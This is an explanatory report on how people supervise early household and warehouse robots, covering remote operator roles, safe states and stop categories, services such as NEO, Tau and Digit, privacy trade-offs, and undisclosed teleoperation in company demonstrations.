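# Human supervision, teleoperation fallback and remote stops in early autonomous robot deployments

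## What the remote person is there to do, and what counts as a safe state

Companies have begun to put robots that run on learned control software into homes and warehouses, with people to supervise them and handle what they cannot yet do reliably. Some of these people work remotely, watching camera feeds, answering requests for help or controlling the robots' arms. Others stand in the same room with a wireless stop button.

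A remote operator is a person away from the robot who can watch it, advise it, steer it or command it to stop. An operator whose job is to prevent harm has to notice the trouble, decide what to do and send a command that takes effect before the harm occurs. The central question about these deployments is whether a remote operator can do this in time, and a second is how the answer changes when one person looks after many robots.

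A two-legged humanoid may be carrying a pan of hot oil across a kitchen when a child walks in. Nothing has broken, and the robot is doing what its owner asked. But the oil is dangerous even when the robot stands still, and the robot can fall.

### How a learned policy moves the robot

A learned policy is a trained neural network that turns camera images and an instruction, such as "bring the pan to the counter", into robot motions. *Physical AI*, a survey of the field by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), describes the loop in which it runs. Sensors measure the body and the room. The network uses these measurements and the instruction to output an action, often a short sequence of movements. A controller converts the action into motor commands, the body moves, and new camera images feed the next decision. The network learns its behaviour from demonstrations on robots, practice in simulation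 and feedback from real attempts, rather than from rules that engineers write for the pan or the child.

This makes it hard to list in advance how the robot may fail. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numerical parameters, which nobody can read the way an engineer reads the conditions in a hand-written program. One visible failure can also have several causes. Gao and colleagues point out that if the gripper closes and the cup is not in it, the position estimate may have been out of date, the grasp may have been wrong for that cup, or the motion may have come too late. Conditions also interact, and nobody can test every combination that a family kitchen will produce. In THE COLOSSEUM, a benchmark that changes 14 features of the scene across 20 tasks, the success rates of five models fell by 30 to 50 percent in relative terms, and by at least 75 percent when several changes were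 combined.

A few dozen trials without a failure can't rule out a substantial failure rate. Suppose the robot carries the pan *n* times without a mishap. If its true chance of failure per trip is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trips is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives the upper limit on the failure rate at 95 percent confidence, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. Gao and colleagues put the limit at 13.9 percent for 20 clean trips, or about one failure in seven trips, and at 5.8 percent for 50. The limit also holds only for conditions like those of the trials, so it doesn't cover a kitchen with a child in it unless the testers included one.

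Engineers have systematic methods for finding hazards. System-Theoretic Process Analysis, for example, considers what happens if each command a controller can issue is missing, unsafe, badly timed or applied for too long. This would identify "keeps walking after a child has entered", but it cannot guarantee that the analyst's picture of the system is complete. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), the safety standard for personal care robots, similarly warns that its list of typical hazards "should not be considered all-inclusive". It requires manufacturers to add their own analysis, with particular attention to wrong decisions by the robot and to people or animals that move unexpectedly, for instance by jumping in front of it. A manufacturer therefore has to foresee the child, but can only estimate statistically what the policy will do when the child appears. The people supervising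 the robot are there partly to handle cases that those estimates miss.

### Four jobs under one name

ISO defines an operator as the person who changes the robot's programs and parameters and who starts, monitors and stops it. The definition covers jobs that differ considerably in what the person must see and how quickly they must act. For driverless vehicles, *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) reports a common split into remote driving, remote assistance and remote monitoring, although standards bodies and industry groups still disagree on what to call the three together. Robots in buildings add a fourth role, a person who stands beside the machine.

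In **direct teleoperation**, the counterpart of remote driving, the remote operator moves the robot continuously, for example with a headset and hand controllers. The operator needs a live picture good enough to judge distances, and any network delay affects every movement. In the kitchen, an operator who is already steering could stop the robot walking, turn the pan away from the child and set it down on the nearest surface. An operator who is not yet steering first needs a takeover, in which control passes from the robot's own software to a person, and the child keeps walking while this happens.

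In **remote assistance**, the robot keeps control of its motion, and the remote operator answers questions or approves plans. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) uses the definition in SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary of driving automation, in which a remote human gives "information or advice" when the vehicle meets a situation it cannot manage, so that the trip can continue. The person might place waypoints with a mouse while the vehicle handles the lower-level driving. An assistant needs a clear view of the situation and the question, and has time to think if the robot can wait safely. For the kitchen robot, the assistant could approve a different route or tell it to put the pan on the table. The robot has to request this help, so the assistant will not be asked about a problem the software does not detect.

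**Passive monitoring.** The remote operator watches the robot but does not control its motion. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* treats monitoring as an activity that makes assistance or remote driving possible, not as a separate category. For safety it should be separate, because the operator has a different task, which is to spot the child unprompted, perhaps after hours in which nothing happened. The operator needs a view of both the doorway and the robot's hands. On seeing the child, the operator could send a stop command if the job includes one, but otherwise can only alert somebody else.

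**An attendant on site** sees the whole room directly, may hear the child before the child appears, and does not depend on a video link. The stop button gives only one command, so the attendant cannot use it to choose where the pan ends up. But the attendant can call out to the child or step in between, which nobody at a distance can do. The attendant needs line of sight, steady attention and some knowledge of when stopping this particular robot is a bad idea.

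One person may fill several of these roles within a few minutes, first watching, then answering a question, then putting on the headset. An outsider who knows how many "remote operators" a company has therefore knows little about what they could prevent, since that depends on which role the person was filling when the child came through the door.

### When a robot is safe

ISO defines a safe state as one in which the robot "does not present an impending hazard". IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft standard for wireless machine controls, defines it as a "condition which continues to preserve safety". The IEC wording adds duration, which matters when a robot is handling a pan of hot oil. The two definitions can be combined to define a safe state as a condition in which the robot poses no unacceptable risk and can remain without further action.

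A humanoid that stands motionless while holding hot oil above a child does not meet that definition. Neither does a legged robot that freezes mid-stride, which Gao and colleagues note may cause a fall. The kitchen robot is in a safe state once the pan rests on a stable surface out of the child's reach and the robot's posture needs no further correction. Getting there takes several correct movements, so commanding this robot to stop is different from commanding it to reach a safe state.

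For a wheeled warehouse robot with an empty gripper, they may be nearly the same. The surroundings matter too. ISO's *Robotics*, the 2025 safety standard for industrial robots, covers warehouses and other workplaces that exclude the public, where the people near the robot are working adults, but it does not apply to household products. A robot that halts with a heavy box in its arms might be acceptable among staff who know to keep clear, but not in a hallway with a toddler.

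### Stops: who triggers them, and what happens to the power

A person triggers an emergency stop to end or avert danger, and it stays in force until someone resets it. According to ABB's manual for one of its industrial arms, an emergency stop overrides all other robot controls and removes drive power from the motors. The robot's own safety system triggers a protective stop, typically when a sensor detects a person inside a defined zone. In the kitchen, a safety scanner that detected the child would trigger a protective stop, and the attendant's button would trigger an emergency stop.

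*Robot stopping functions*, part of an industrial robot manual, describes the emergency stop as a complementary measure that must not replace safeguarding or other safety functions. Under this rule, having somebody hold an emergency stop button does not justify leaving out the scanner.

The electrical safety standard IEC 60204-1 separately classifies stops into three categories by what happens to motor power. Universal Robots, a maker of robot arms, publishes a short table of the categories and their uses, and its *Glossary* describes how the arm moves in each.

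| Stop category | Motion | Motor power | Use on Universal Robots' arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Uncontrolled: each joint brakes as fast as possible, and the arm may leave its path | Off at once | Faults and breached safety limits |
| 1 | Controlled: the arm stays on its path until it stands still | Off after standstill | Emergency stop |
| 2 | Controlled: the arm stops and holds its position | Stays on | Protective stop |

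Other makers pair triggers and categories differently. The ABB arm uses category 0 for an emergency stop by default, with category 1 as an option. According to Gao and colleagues, IEC 60204-1 generally requires category 0 or 1 for emergency stops, with exceptions where keeping the power on prevents additional hazards and the system monitors the standstill. The exception could be useful for the humanoid, because category 0 removes the power that keeps the robot upright and the pan level. Category 2 can keep the robot upright and the pan level, but the oil remains in the air next to the child.

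### What "safety-rated" promises

A stop is useful only if it works when someone needs it. Engineers design and assess safety-rated equipment to a stated limit on dangerous failures, which leave the safety function unable to act, as when pressing a stop button does nothing. Machine builders use two scales, the safety integrity level (SIL) and the performance level (PL, from a to e). According to *Safety of machinery* (2022), a guide from the German electrical and digital industry association ZVEI, SIL 2 requires an average probability of dangerous failure below 10⁻⁶ per hour, or less than one such failure in a million hours. SIL 3 requires less than 10⁻⁷ per hour, or less than one in ten million hours. PL d and PL e have the same upper limits as SIL 2 and SIL 3 respectively.

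No manufacturer could show this just by running the machine. By the same reasoning as for the pan trips, supporting SIL 2 at 95 percent confidence would take about three million hours without a dangerous failure, or more than 340 years of continuous operation for a single unit. Engineers instead calculate the rate from known component failure rates, duplicated channels and diagnostics that catch faults early, and they take separate measures against design and software errors. It is hard to see how to make that calculation for a learned policy. Gao and colleagues describe an alternative, in which a separate mechanism keeps the policy within a narrower, validated range of behaviour. The mechanism's value depends on it not sharing the policy's faults, because both can fail together if they rely on the same wrong position estimate.

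The rating also does not cover the person. ZVEI advises specifying, for each safety function, the event that triggers it, the response, and the time within which the machine should reach the safe state. For a stop button, the triggering event is the press. The failure rate does not account for whether anyone notices the child and presses the button, so a SIL 3 button keeps its rating even when the person holding it is looking at a different robot.

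### Making safe, putting right, carrying on

Gao and colleagues distinguish three outcomes that people tend to conflate as "recovery". Safe-state recovery removes the immediate hazard, task recovery restores the conditions under which the robot can still reach its goal, and task resumption continues the work. A robot can achieve one without achieving the next.

In the kitchen, safe-state recovery means that the oil is away from the child and the robot is stable. Task recovery means that the child has left the path, the pan is in a known place and the robot has a plan that fits the current room. The old plan may not fit, because it was based on the pan being in the robot's hand and the pan is now on the table. The software therefore has to confirm the state of the robot and the room with fresh observations before reusing any of that plan. Task resumption is the robot picking up the pan and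 walking on.

A remote operator may be very good at task recovery and task resumption. Both benefit from judgement and knowledge that the policy lacks, and once the robot is in a safe state, a slow answer does little more than delay dinner. The time available for safe-state recovery depends on the child. An operator who is already steering has some chance of acting in time, but one who must first notice the problem, wait for a question or take over control may well be too slow. Gao and colleagues conclude that human takeover needs a bounded handover delay, and that the robot needs a safe waiting behaviour of its own where that delay exceeds the remaining safety margin.

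They also want evaluators to count autonomous and human-assisted outcomes separately. Among the assisted outcomes, rescues of stalled tasks should likewise be counted separately from prevented injuries. A company could truthfully report that its remote staff rescue nearly every stalled task, but that figure wouldn't show that they could have kept the oil off the child.

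## How remote operators run and watch robots in homes and warehouses

Few humanoid robots do paid work yet. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works*, a February 2026 review of robot performance outside demonstrations, found that autonomous robots already deliver food and carry goods around warehouses commercially, but most household and industrial tasks have not reached that stage. Estimates of how many humanoids exist conflict. Barclays counted 15,000 deployed in 2025, 90% of them in industrial settings, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports that Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, put the year's installations at about 20,000 but thought that only a few thousand were actually working and that most of the rest were for entertainment. On either count, humanoids have spent very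 little time working around the public, and the work of their remote operators varies by company.

### NEO and the booked expert

In October 2025, the California humanoid maker 1X began taking orders for NEO, a soft-bodied, two-legged home robot that weighs 66 pounds and costs $20,000, or $499 a month. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), the company's launch announcement, says the owner gives NEO a list of chores and a time to do them. NEO is meant to do the chores it knows, with functions from the first day including opening doors, fetching items and turning off the lights. For a chore it doesn't know, the owner can use Expert Mode by scheduling a session with a "1X Expert".

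At the agreed time, a 1X employee puts on a VR headset, looks through the robot's cameras and controls the robot's movements. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2025) gives vacuuming and cleaning the bathroom as chores that would need this direct teleoperation.

NEO's owners decide when an operator may take over and what the operator may do, the technology site TechSpot reports. Rings of light at the robot's ears change colour while someone is in control, according to TechSpot, but a visitor would have to know what the colours mean. The trade publication The Robot Report says that owners can also mark areas the robot will not enter, and that NEO can blur the faces of people it meets.

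These controls protect the household from the operator but do little to protect it from the robot. An owner can book an expert for the laundry, but not for an unexpected danger such as a child walking under a pan of hot oil. Jang and colleagues also promote NEO as a robot whose owner can schedule chores and come back to a cleaner home, so it may be working with neither a remote operator nor an adult in the room. 1X may monitor its robots in some other way between sessions, but the booked expert doesn't supervise them then. This matters because NEO sometimes falls over, as Merritt notes, and its soft cover only partly reduces the danger from its 66-pound weight.

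Expert Mode is also still mostly a plan. At launch, 1X promised first deliveries in 2026. In the spring it opened a factory in Hayward, California, with a target of 10,000 robots in the first year, but The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* reported that the first units were going to internal testing and the company's own home-testing programme. 1X then aimed to reach private customers by the end of the year, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. On October 9, *1X NEO Review (2026)* (Mchunu, 2026) still described NEO as available for consumers to pre-order. It is unclear whether any paying household had one by early December. Outsiders have therefore seen Expert Mode mainly in demonstrations and press visits, such as a Wall Street Journal test in which NEO did nothing autonomously.

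### Tau Robotics and an operator for every robot

Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, sells robot cleaning visits rather than the robots themselves. It launched the service in July 2026 as an invitation-only pilot for 1,000 households, at $30 for an hour with one robot. By November the price was $60 for a weekly visit with two robots, or $100 for a single visit. By early December, Tau had added Los Angeles to the service area on its website (Maxam, 2026, *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots*).

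Tau's staff bring the robot to the home. An adult has to stay for the whole visit, so the resident cannot just leave a key or a door code, according to The Gadgeteer's detailed review of the company's terms, *Tau’s $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage* (2026). The resident can declare a room, a corner or a glass cabinet off limits, and the robot stays out of bedrooms and bathrooms unless the resident opts in. A trained operator at Tau's facility runs the robot through its cameras, with one operator for each robot.

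Accounts differ on how much of the work the operator does. Min (2026), in *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home*, writes that the operator controls the robot and that it is not autonomous. Alexander Koch, Tau's chief executive, described the operators to CBS News as technicians who supervise the AI and step in when the robot gets stuck. Song (2026), in *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city*, reports that the operator and the AI control the robot together.

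All three can be true within one visit, because the operator chooses when to let the robot attempt a task and when to steer. Koch said in August that humans mostly direct where the robot vacuums, and cofounder Cornelia Weinzierl later said that it could vacuum and mop without help. When the robot makes beds or folds laundry, it copies the operator's motions, which sensors transmit to it.

This arrangement has a large safety advantage over a booked expert because the operator is already wearing the headset and looking through the robot's cameras, so nobody has to find an operator before a takeover. Tau also gives the operator an explicit safety task. Koch told CBS News that the technicians watch to keep people and robots from getting too close, and that if anything goes wrong they can put the robot into a safety mode in which it lies down on the floor.

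Lying down is better for a two-legged robot than having its power cut, because a robot on the floor doesn't have to balance. But lying down takes time and some clear floor, and the robot has to be able to make the movement.

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave CBS News good reasons for keeping that distance. He said these machines are heavier than they look, and one that has fallen may hit anyone nearby as it thrashes about trying to get up. Its grippers can also pinch a person who tries to lift it. "You wouldn't want this thing anywhere near a child or a baby," Goldberg said. Tau's protection against such injuries depends on what the operator can see. The cameras are on the robot's head and wrists, so they may not show someone coming up from behind.

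The operator can talk to the resident through a one-way speaker but cannot hear the reply, because Tau keeps the robot's microphones off for privacy. The operator would not hear a shout of "stop" either, although The Gadgeteer reports that anyone present may stop the visit at any point. A resident who ends the visit loses the $30 fee unless Tau decides to refund it.

The best outside account of the service comes from an MIT Technology Review reporter who booked it without at first identifying as a journalist. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026) summarises what happened. On the first visit, the robot struggled on the building's front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Weinzierl blamed heat, which had shut down the remote operator's equipment. The second visit went better, though the robot left taps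 dripping and knocked things over.

According to Weinzierl, the robot in the home stalled because supervision equipment elsewhere overheated. A stall is tolerable when the robot is holding something harmless, such as a duster. But during those minutes, the person responsible for keeping people clear of the robot may have been unable to steer it, and perhaps unable to see.

Tau had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings by November. Even if 200 visits caused no injuries, the calculation used earlier for the pan of oil would put the upper limit on the injury rate at about 1.5 percent per visit. Koch wants to do 1,000 cleanings a week in San Francisco by 2027. A 1.5 percent rate would then mean 15 injuries a week, so the record so far is too short to show whether the service is acceptable or terrible.

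### Brief corrections instead of constant control

An operator for every robot is expensive, so other companies hope to need a person only for the hard moments. Gatsby, another San Francisco service, charges a flat $150 per visit for a humanoid that washes dishes, cleans floors, makes beds and folds laundry. The customer books through an app, and no human cleaner comes. Geekspin's *The Jetsons future is here, robots will clean your home for $150* reports that a remote operator may take control for the harder parts of a job. Gatsby said it completed a fully autonomous clean in May 2026, but one visit without help doesn't mean that most visits go that way.

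In July 2026 the radio host Kim Komando warned listeners about a household robot costing about $8,000 whose fine print allows a person to look through its cameras (*$8K robot butler comes with hidden stranger*, 2026). The episode's summary does not name the robot.

A brief remote correction works well when a robot drops a sock. The software reports the failed grasp, or somebody notices it, and an operator looks through the cameras, moves the gripper and hands control back. The robot loses a little time, and the company gains an example of how to pick up the sock. But the operator sees the home only after a chore has gone wrong. If a toddler reaches for the robot's elbow joint while it is folding laundry perfectly, the chore needs no correction, so an operator may not be watching.

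Some companies put a person in the room with the robot instead of relying on a remote operator. X Square Robot, a Chinese company, has sent robots into homes alongside human cleaners for roughly $7, according to The Gadgeteer. The cleaner also serves as an on-site attendant. Where labour is cheap enough, this may be both the simplest way to finish the job and a safer one.

### Warehouses and factories

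Agility Robotics makes Digit, a two-legged robot that moves plastic totes between shelves, conveyors and carts. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025) describes how a site runs it. Staff use Agility Arc, the company's cloud software, to map the work area and to set up, schedule and monitor a workflow. Digit finds its position by reading QR codes on the equipment. In a demonstration with wheeled carts from Zebra Technologies, Digit's cloud software signaled when a transfer was complete, which triggered the cart's next move. Once the workflow is running, nobody has to start or approve each cycle.

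Digit does this inside a defined work zone. Keeping people out of the zone provides much of the protection that a watching operator provides in a Tau home, because a robot with nobody near it can drop a tote or fall without hitting anyone. The robot also has warning lights and an emergency stop. Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, said the company was working towards letting Digit operate outside the zone. Agility would then need another way to keep people and the robot apart.

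People use the cloud software mostly to monitor production remotely. The screen that Wise read out at a trade show in 2025 displayed 66 totes per hour and availability of 98 to 100 percent. A supervisor watching those figures would soon learn that Digit had stopped. But the figures could look normal while someone was climbing into the work zone, so barriers, sensors or a colleague nearby have to detect that.

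It is harder to establish how many people stand near Digit, who employs them, and whether one of them carries a wireless stop. By July 2025, the logistics company GXO had used Digit for more than a year and the bearing maker Schaeffler for several months, but Automation World's account of the two sites describes the work, not the staffing.

Agility's deployments are small enough that almost any supervision arrangement would be affordable, including a full-time minder for each robot at a three-robot site. Nexithon Technologies, citing the filing for Agility's stock market listing in November 2026, reports three robots at Agility's flagship customer, nine committed facilities and one deployment that a customer has confirmed. Agility's revenue for the first half of the year was $174,362. Agility also has an order from a related party for 1,000 robots, to ship in 2027, so its current staffing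 is weak evidence of how it will staff deployments then.

Remote operators have a clearer role at other factories. Apptronik has been piloting its Apollo humanoid at Mercedes-Benz and GXO, and Sacra's *$5T/year human-shaped Roomba*, an investor's guide to the industry, says remote operators make such pilots workable. They step in when the robot fails, which keeps the line moving around the clock, and their interventions supply training data. The home market has also begun with human backup, although Sacra says robots in private homes would have to cope "without a human backstop". Tau has an operator on every robot and an adult in every home, which is more human backup than anyone has documented for Digit.

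### The operators' work

Some robot operators never deal with customers and instead record demonstrations for training robots. The Los Angeles Times article *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) profiles Fernando Flores, who can spend eight hours a day using a robot to pour the same cup of coffee so that humanoids can learn to do it.

Tau's operators collect training data while they clean kitchens. *Tau Robotics*, a profile by Pebblebed, one of Tau's investors, lists the data the robot stores on each visit, including video from its head and wrists, joint positions, forces and the state of its balance. Tau combines this data with the operator's commands, so each moment of the visit becomes an example of what the robot saw and what a competent person did in response. Tau uses these examples to train models that turn camera images and a written instruction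 into movements.

According to Tau's policy, recording is "why the service is priced the way it is". Each robot costs Tau $50,000 to make, CBS News reports. At $30 an hour, it would have to clean for nearly 1,700 hours to pay for itself, not counting the operator, the driver or repairs. Song counted eight humanoids at the company in August, most of them used for development.

Recording training data can conflict with safety. Examples from situations the robot handles badly are especially useful for training, and one way to find those situations is to let it try. An operator who takes over early has a larger safety margin but learns less about what the robot would have done. Recording can also draw attention away from hazards, since a person guiding two grippers around a wine glass is looking at the glass and not at the door a child might come through. The hours of work recorded are therefore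 a poor guide to the hours spent watching carefully. This doesn't show that Tau's operators take chances, and the company may well have firm rules about when to step in.

Robohub's *Humanoid home robots are on the market* warns that household robots could extend the poor working conditions found in the technology industry's remote online work. This work often means long hours and low pay for people in developing countries, and sometimes exposure to disturbing scenes. The concern is reasonable, but there is little evidence about robot operators in particular. Tau sends live video only to operator stations in its own building, so its operators do not match the description of a distant, outsourced workforce. However, an outside vendor that labels the footage has view-only access, and its workers, who are not mentioned in the publicity, see the same kitchens and living rooms.

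Tau and its investor both describe the operators as trained, but neither gives the length or content of the training. Pay, shift lengths and breaks are also unclear at both Tau and 1X. These details affect safety because an operator may be less reliable in the seventh hour of wearing a headset than in the first. They will matter more as the service grows. If each of Koch's 1,000 weekly cleanings takes an hour and uses two robots, Tau would need 2,000 operator-hours a week, or 50 people working full time with no gaps between visits.

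Crowe (2025), in *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X's NEO humanoid*, thinks that companies should embrace teleoperation. Crowe, who edits robotics coverage at The Robot Report's publisher, had yet to see a humanoid complete a chore such as laundry from start to finish, and proposed that 1X present NEO as a robot that remote workers operate in homes, hotels and eldercare. Customers would get a robot that does what they paid for, and 1X would collect revenue and training data long before autonomy matures. Crowe argues for this on commercial grounds, but it would probably also be safer than a robot that works alone with occasional remote help, because a person would be at the controls for the whole session.

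### Privacy and the operator's view

The main public objection to these services is that they let strangers see inside the home. Goldberg points out that a robot's cameras may pick up receipts and bills as it tidies. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* describes another fear, common among Reddit commenters, that somebody could remotely use a robot's cameras and hands to ransack the house. Tau does not blur faces in its recordings, takes a perpetual licence to use them and keeps them indefinitely unless a customer asks for deletion. The company acknowledges that deletion cannot remove what a trained model has already learned from them.

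Tau says it uses no facial recognition, records no sound and does not sell customers' data. It keeps the live feed inside its building, although staff can reach stored video from elsewhere. 1X says it does not build profiles of its customers or sell their data, and that they can opt out of contributing to NEO's training. NEO's ear lights match a recommendation in *Privacy in the age of robotics*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The paper calls for clear indicators because people's sense of privacy can depend on whether a robot is autonomous or has a remote operator. These privacy measures are the companies' own commitments, and householders have no way to check who watched a recording afterwards.

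Kyle Vogt, who co-founded the driverless car company Cruise and now runs a home robot start-up, has argued that people accept such privacy trade-offs more readily than critics expect, as they did with Airbnb and Uber. Crowe reports the comparison with some sympathy, but it is incomplete. A robot's customer may be giving up privacy for safety as well as for the robot's services, whereas an Uber passenger gives up some privacy for a ride.

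Several of the privacy protections work by taking information away from the operator. With the microphones off, the operator cannot hear a child in the hallway. A no-go zone keeps the cameras out of a room, so the operator cannot see a child who is about to come out of it. NEO's owner decides when someone may look through its cameras, so by default nobody is watching. Blurring faces limits the operator least because the rest of the body stays visible, though it could hide that somebody is frightened or in pain.

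A company could reduce the conflict, for example with software on the robot that detects a shout and stops the motion without sending any sound to the operator. For now, households that choose the most private settings may also be choosing the least supervision, and the companies' descriptions of those settings would not alert them to this.

### What the remote person is for

The companies present their remote staff in different ways, and most of them do not promise safety.

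| Service | What the remote person is there to do, as presented | Unclear from public accounts |
|---|---|---|
| NEO | Complete chores the robot doesn't know and teach it | Whether anyone watches between booked sessions, and how fast an expert could join in an emergency |
| Tau | Direct and perform chores, keep people at a distance, make the robot lie down | Whether Tau's staff stay in the home, how a resident's stop reaches the robot, what the robot does if the link fails while it is holding something |
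| Gatsby | Take over the harder parts of a job | How much of a visit is under remote control, and who notices a hazard that isn't part of a chore |
| Digit | Schedule and monitor workflows | Who on site can stop the robot, and how many people each site assigns to it |
| Apollo | Keep production running and supply training data | How many operators there are per robot, and whether any of them has a safety role |

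Tau is the exception. Its claim is demanding because an operator who keeps people away from the robot must watch constantly and respond quickly, unlike one who only finishes chores.

Koch expects to phase the technicians out around 2028 or 2029, when the robots are more self-sufficient. A robot could clean every surface in the house without help and still depend on a person to notice the toddler behind it.

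## What people were doing in demonstrations that looked autonomous

Few people have seen a humanoid robot in person, so most rely on company videos and staged events to judge how much supervision one needs. These are poor evidence because a robot that appears to be working alone may be following a script or copying the movements of a person in another room, or it may have someone just out of view ready to stop it.

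### How people help without being seen

In live steering, or direct teleoperation, a remote operator moves the robot while the audience watches. Human-like gestures and natural conversation are weak signs of teleoperation, though viewers often rely on them. A policy trained on recordings of people may also move like a person, and software can hold a conversation. Better evidence usually comes from outside the performance, when the company discloses the operator or an employee talks about it.

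In scripted motion, engineers program a sequence of movements in advance and the robot replays it. This works as long as every object is where the engineers expected it to be. A spectator at a live demonstration can therefore test for a script by moving an object the robot is about to grasp, such as a cup, but someone watching a video can't. If the robot closes its hand where the cup was, it was probably replaying a script. If the hand follows the cup, either a policy or a remote operator could be controlling it.

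An uncut clip shows that nobody edited the take, but not how many takes people chose it from. If the robot succeeds with probability *p* on each take, and the takes are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* takes is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A robot that succeeds 9 percent of the time has about a 91 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 25 takes. A robot that succeeds 56 percent of the time needs only three takes for similar odds, but the two published clips could look the same.

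Somebody may also reset the scene between attempts by putting the cup back, turning its handle towards the robot or clearing the counter. People in the room would see this, but a viewer at home would see only a robot that always finds its cup within easy reach, and perhaps a cut between tasks.

A person who holds a stop button but never presses it is the hardest to detect. The robot is controlling its own motion, so an "autonomous" label would be accurate. If the person does press the button, the stop may look like an ordinary pause, or the company may discard that take. Keeping an attendant nearby is a sensible precaution, but viewers who don't know about the attendant may conclude that the robot is safe without one.

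### Optimus at the party

Tesla first let outsiders mix with its Optimus humanoids on October 10, 2024, at its "We, Robot" event in Burbank, California. According to PC Gamer, chief executive Elon Musk told the audience that Optimus was "not a canned video" and that the robots would walk among them. The robots poured drinks, gave high fives and played rock, paper, scissors.

At Tesla's Cybercab event, employees stationed elsewhere oversaw many of the Optimus robots' interactions and remotely controlled some of what the robots did, according to people familiar with it. *Tesla Optimus bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024), a story by Bloomberg reporters in the Los Angeles Times, also reports that the robots walked using their own AI. Musk did not mention the employees in the webcast. He had asked for the robots only about three weeks before the event, and one of the sources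 said this left too little time to get the software ready.

PC Gamer relayed a stronger claim, from the car site Jalopnik, that employees had controlled the robots the entire time, but could not confirm it. Bloomberg's account is probably more reliable, because it is more specific and its sources knew the company's operations. If Bloomberg is right, Optimus was partly autonomous that night, with software moving the legs while people controlled other parts of the performance.

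Guests at Tesla's event had some chance of learning that people were controlling the Optimus robots remotely, since one robot told an attendee, "Today, I'm assisted by a human; I'm not yet fully autonomous." But Gene Munster, a fund manager who follows technology companies professionally, said he was fooled. Axios' *Tesla Optimus humanoid robot needed human help at AI event* (2024) reported that Tesla responded to the controversy over the remote control by posting another video of the robot's capabilities.

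An Optimus fell over while handing out water bottles at an event in Tesla's Miami showroom on December 6 and 7, 2025. Tesla's invitation, *The Future of Autonomy Visualized*, offered a journey inside the "digital mind" that guides its cars and Optimus. A visitor's video shows the robot knocking over several bottles and then lifting its arms as a person would to take off a VR headset, according to Gizmodo. The arms drop heavily, one hits a bottle, and the robot goes limp and falls backwards.

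A remote operator most likely took off the headset while the robot was still copying the operator's arms, but the video isn't enough to confirm this. Tesla has trained its robots with workers in motion-capture suits and VR headsets, so a learned policy could conceivably have reproduced a gesture from the end of a recording. *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that the cause was unknown and that Tesla had not immediately replied to questions.

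Musk has denied that anyone was controlling Optimus on other occasions. In October 2025, he described a martial arts video as "AI, not tele-operated" and said that nobody was controlling the robot that performed kung fu at that month's premiere of *Tron: Ares*. Both statements could be true, but they don't establish who was controlling the robot in Miami.

### NEO in the Journal's test and in 1X's own videos

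1X was more open about its operator. When Joanna Stern tested NEO for the Wall Street Journal in October 2025, a voice said, "I am a remote operator in a different room in the building." Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), a review of robot makers' videos, quotes the exchange. The operator controlled everything NEO did in the test, according to the drone news site DroneXL.

NEO was slow even with a person seeing and deciding for it. DroneXL reported that it took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the refrigerator, two minutes to fold a sweater, and five minutes to put three glasses and some dishes into the dishwasher. NEO also nearly fell over while closing the dishwasher, according to Stern's article, quoted in Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo* (2025). The operator was in the same building, so the test didn't show how well NEO would respond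 to someone steering it from across the country.

A test in which a person steers the robot throughout can't show what the software would have done alone, so DroneXL's conclusion that NEO could not perform a single task autonomously goes too far.

1X's own launch video, released the same week, includes autonomous scenes. The technology reviewer Marques Brownlee pointed out that the company had labelled two, in which NEO gets the door and puts away dishes. Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, replied that every action shown with text from the AI planner was fully autonomous. This disclosure is useful, but viewers still have to infer that a person was steering in the other scenes. Token Runner found that the company's post of the video on X drew more than 69 million impressions. The text of the post had no label.

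The company was less clear in July 2026, when it announced new hands for the robot without explaining how it had controlled them in the accompanying clips. Each hand has 25 degrees of freedom, or independent directions of movement. 1X's *NEO’s Hands* (2026) lists what NEO can do with them, including picking coins out of a wallet, installing light bulbs, building with Lego and sorting grapes by colour. The company wrote that NEO could now perform "virtually any task a human can do with their hands".

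The magazine WIRED got an early look and reported that engineers had programmed some of the movements in advance and steered others live, according to the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 in *这个机器人的手，有点灵活过头了* (2026). It is unclear from 爱范儿's account which clips used which method. The difference matters for a task such as sorting grapes by colour, because if an engineer was steering, the engineer did the sorting and the clip doesn't show whether the robot can tell the colours apart.

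### Demonstrations labelled autonomous

Some videos are clearly labelled. Token Runner checked ten videos from six makers on October 28, 2026. Three, all from the California company Figure, were labelled as autonomous, and one from the Chinese company AGIBOT was partly labelled. Five had no label either way: three from Boston Dynamics and one each from the Chinese makers Unitree and UBTECH. None indicated when a person was steering.

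Ten videos are a small sample, and Token Runner left the tenth, from 1X, unchecked because it had no captions. This suggests the count may miss labels that appear only on screen. The count is decent evidence that labelling is inconsistent, but it doesn't show that the unlabelled robots had operators.

Unitree labelled a September 2026 post "Fully Autonomous" but did not use the label for the October launch of its H2-X robot, which drew more than 14 million impressions. This selective use suggests that the company means something by the phrase. But Unitree does not say how many takes it filmed or what any nearby staff were doing, so viewers have little evidence for the label besides the company's word.

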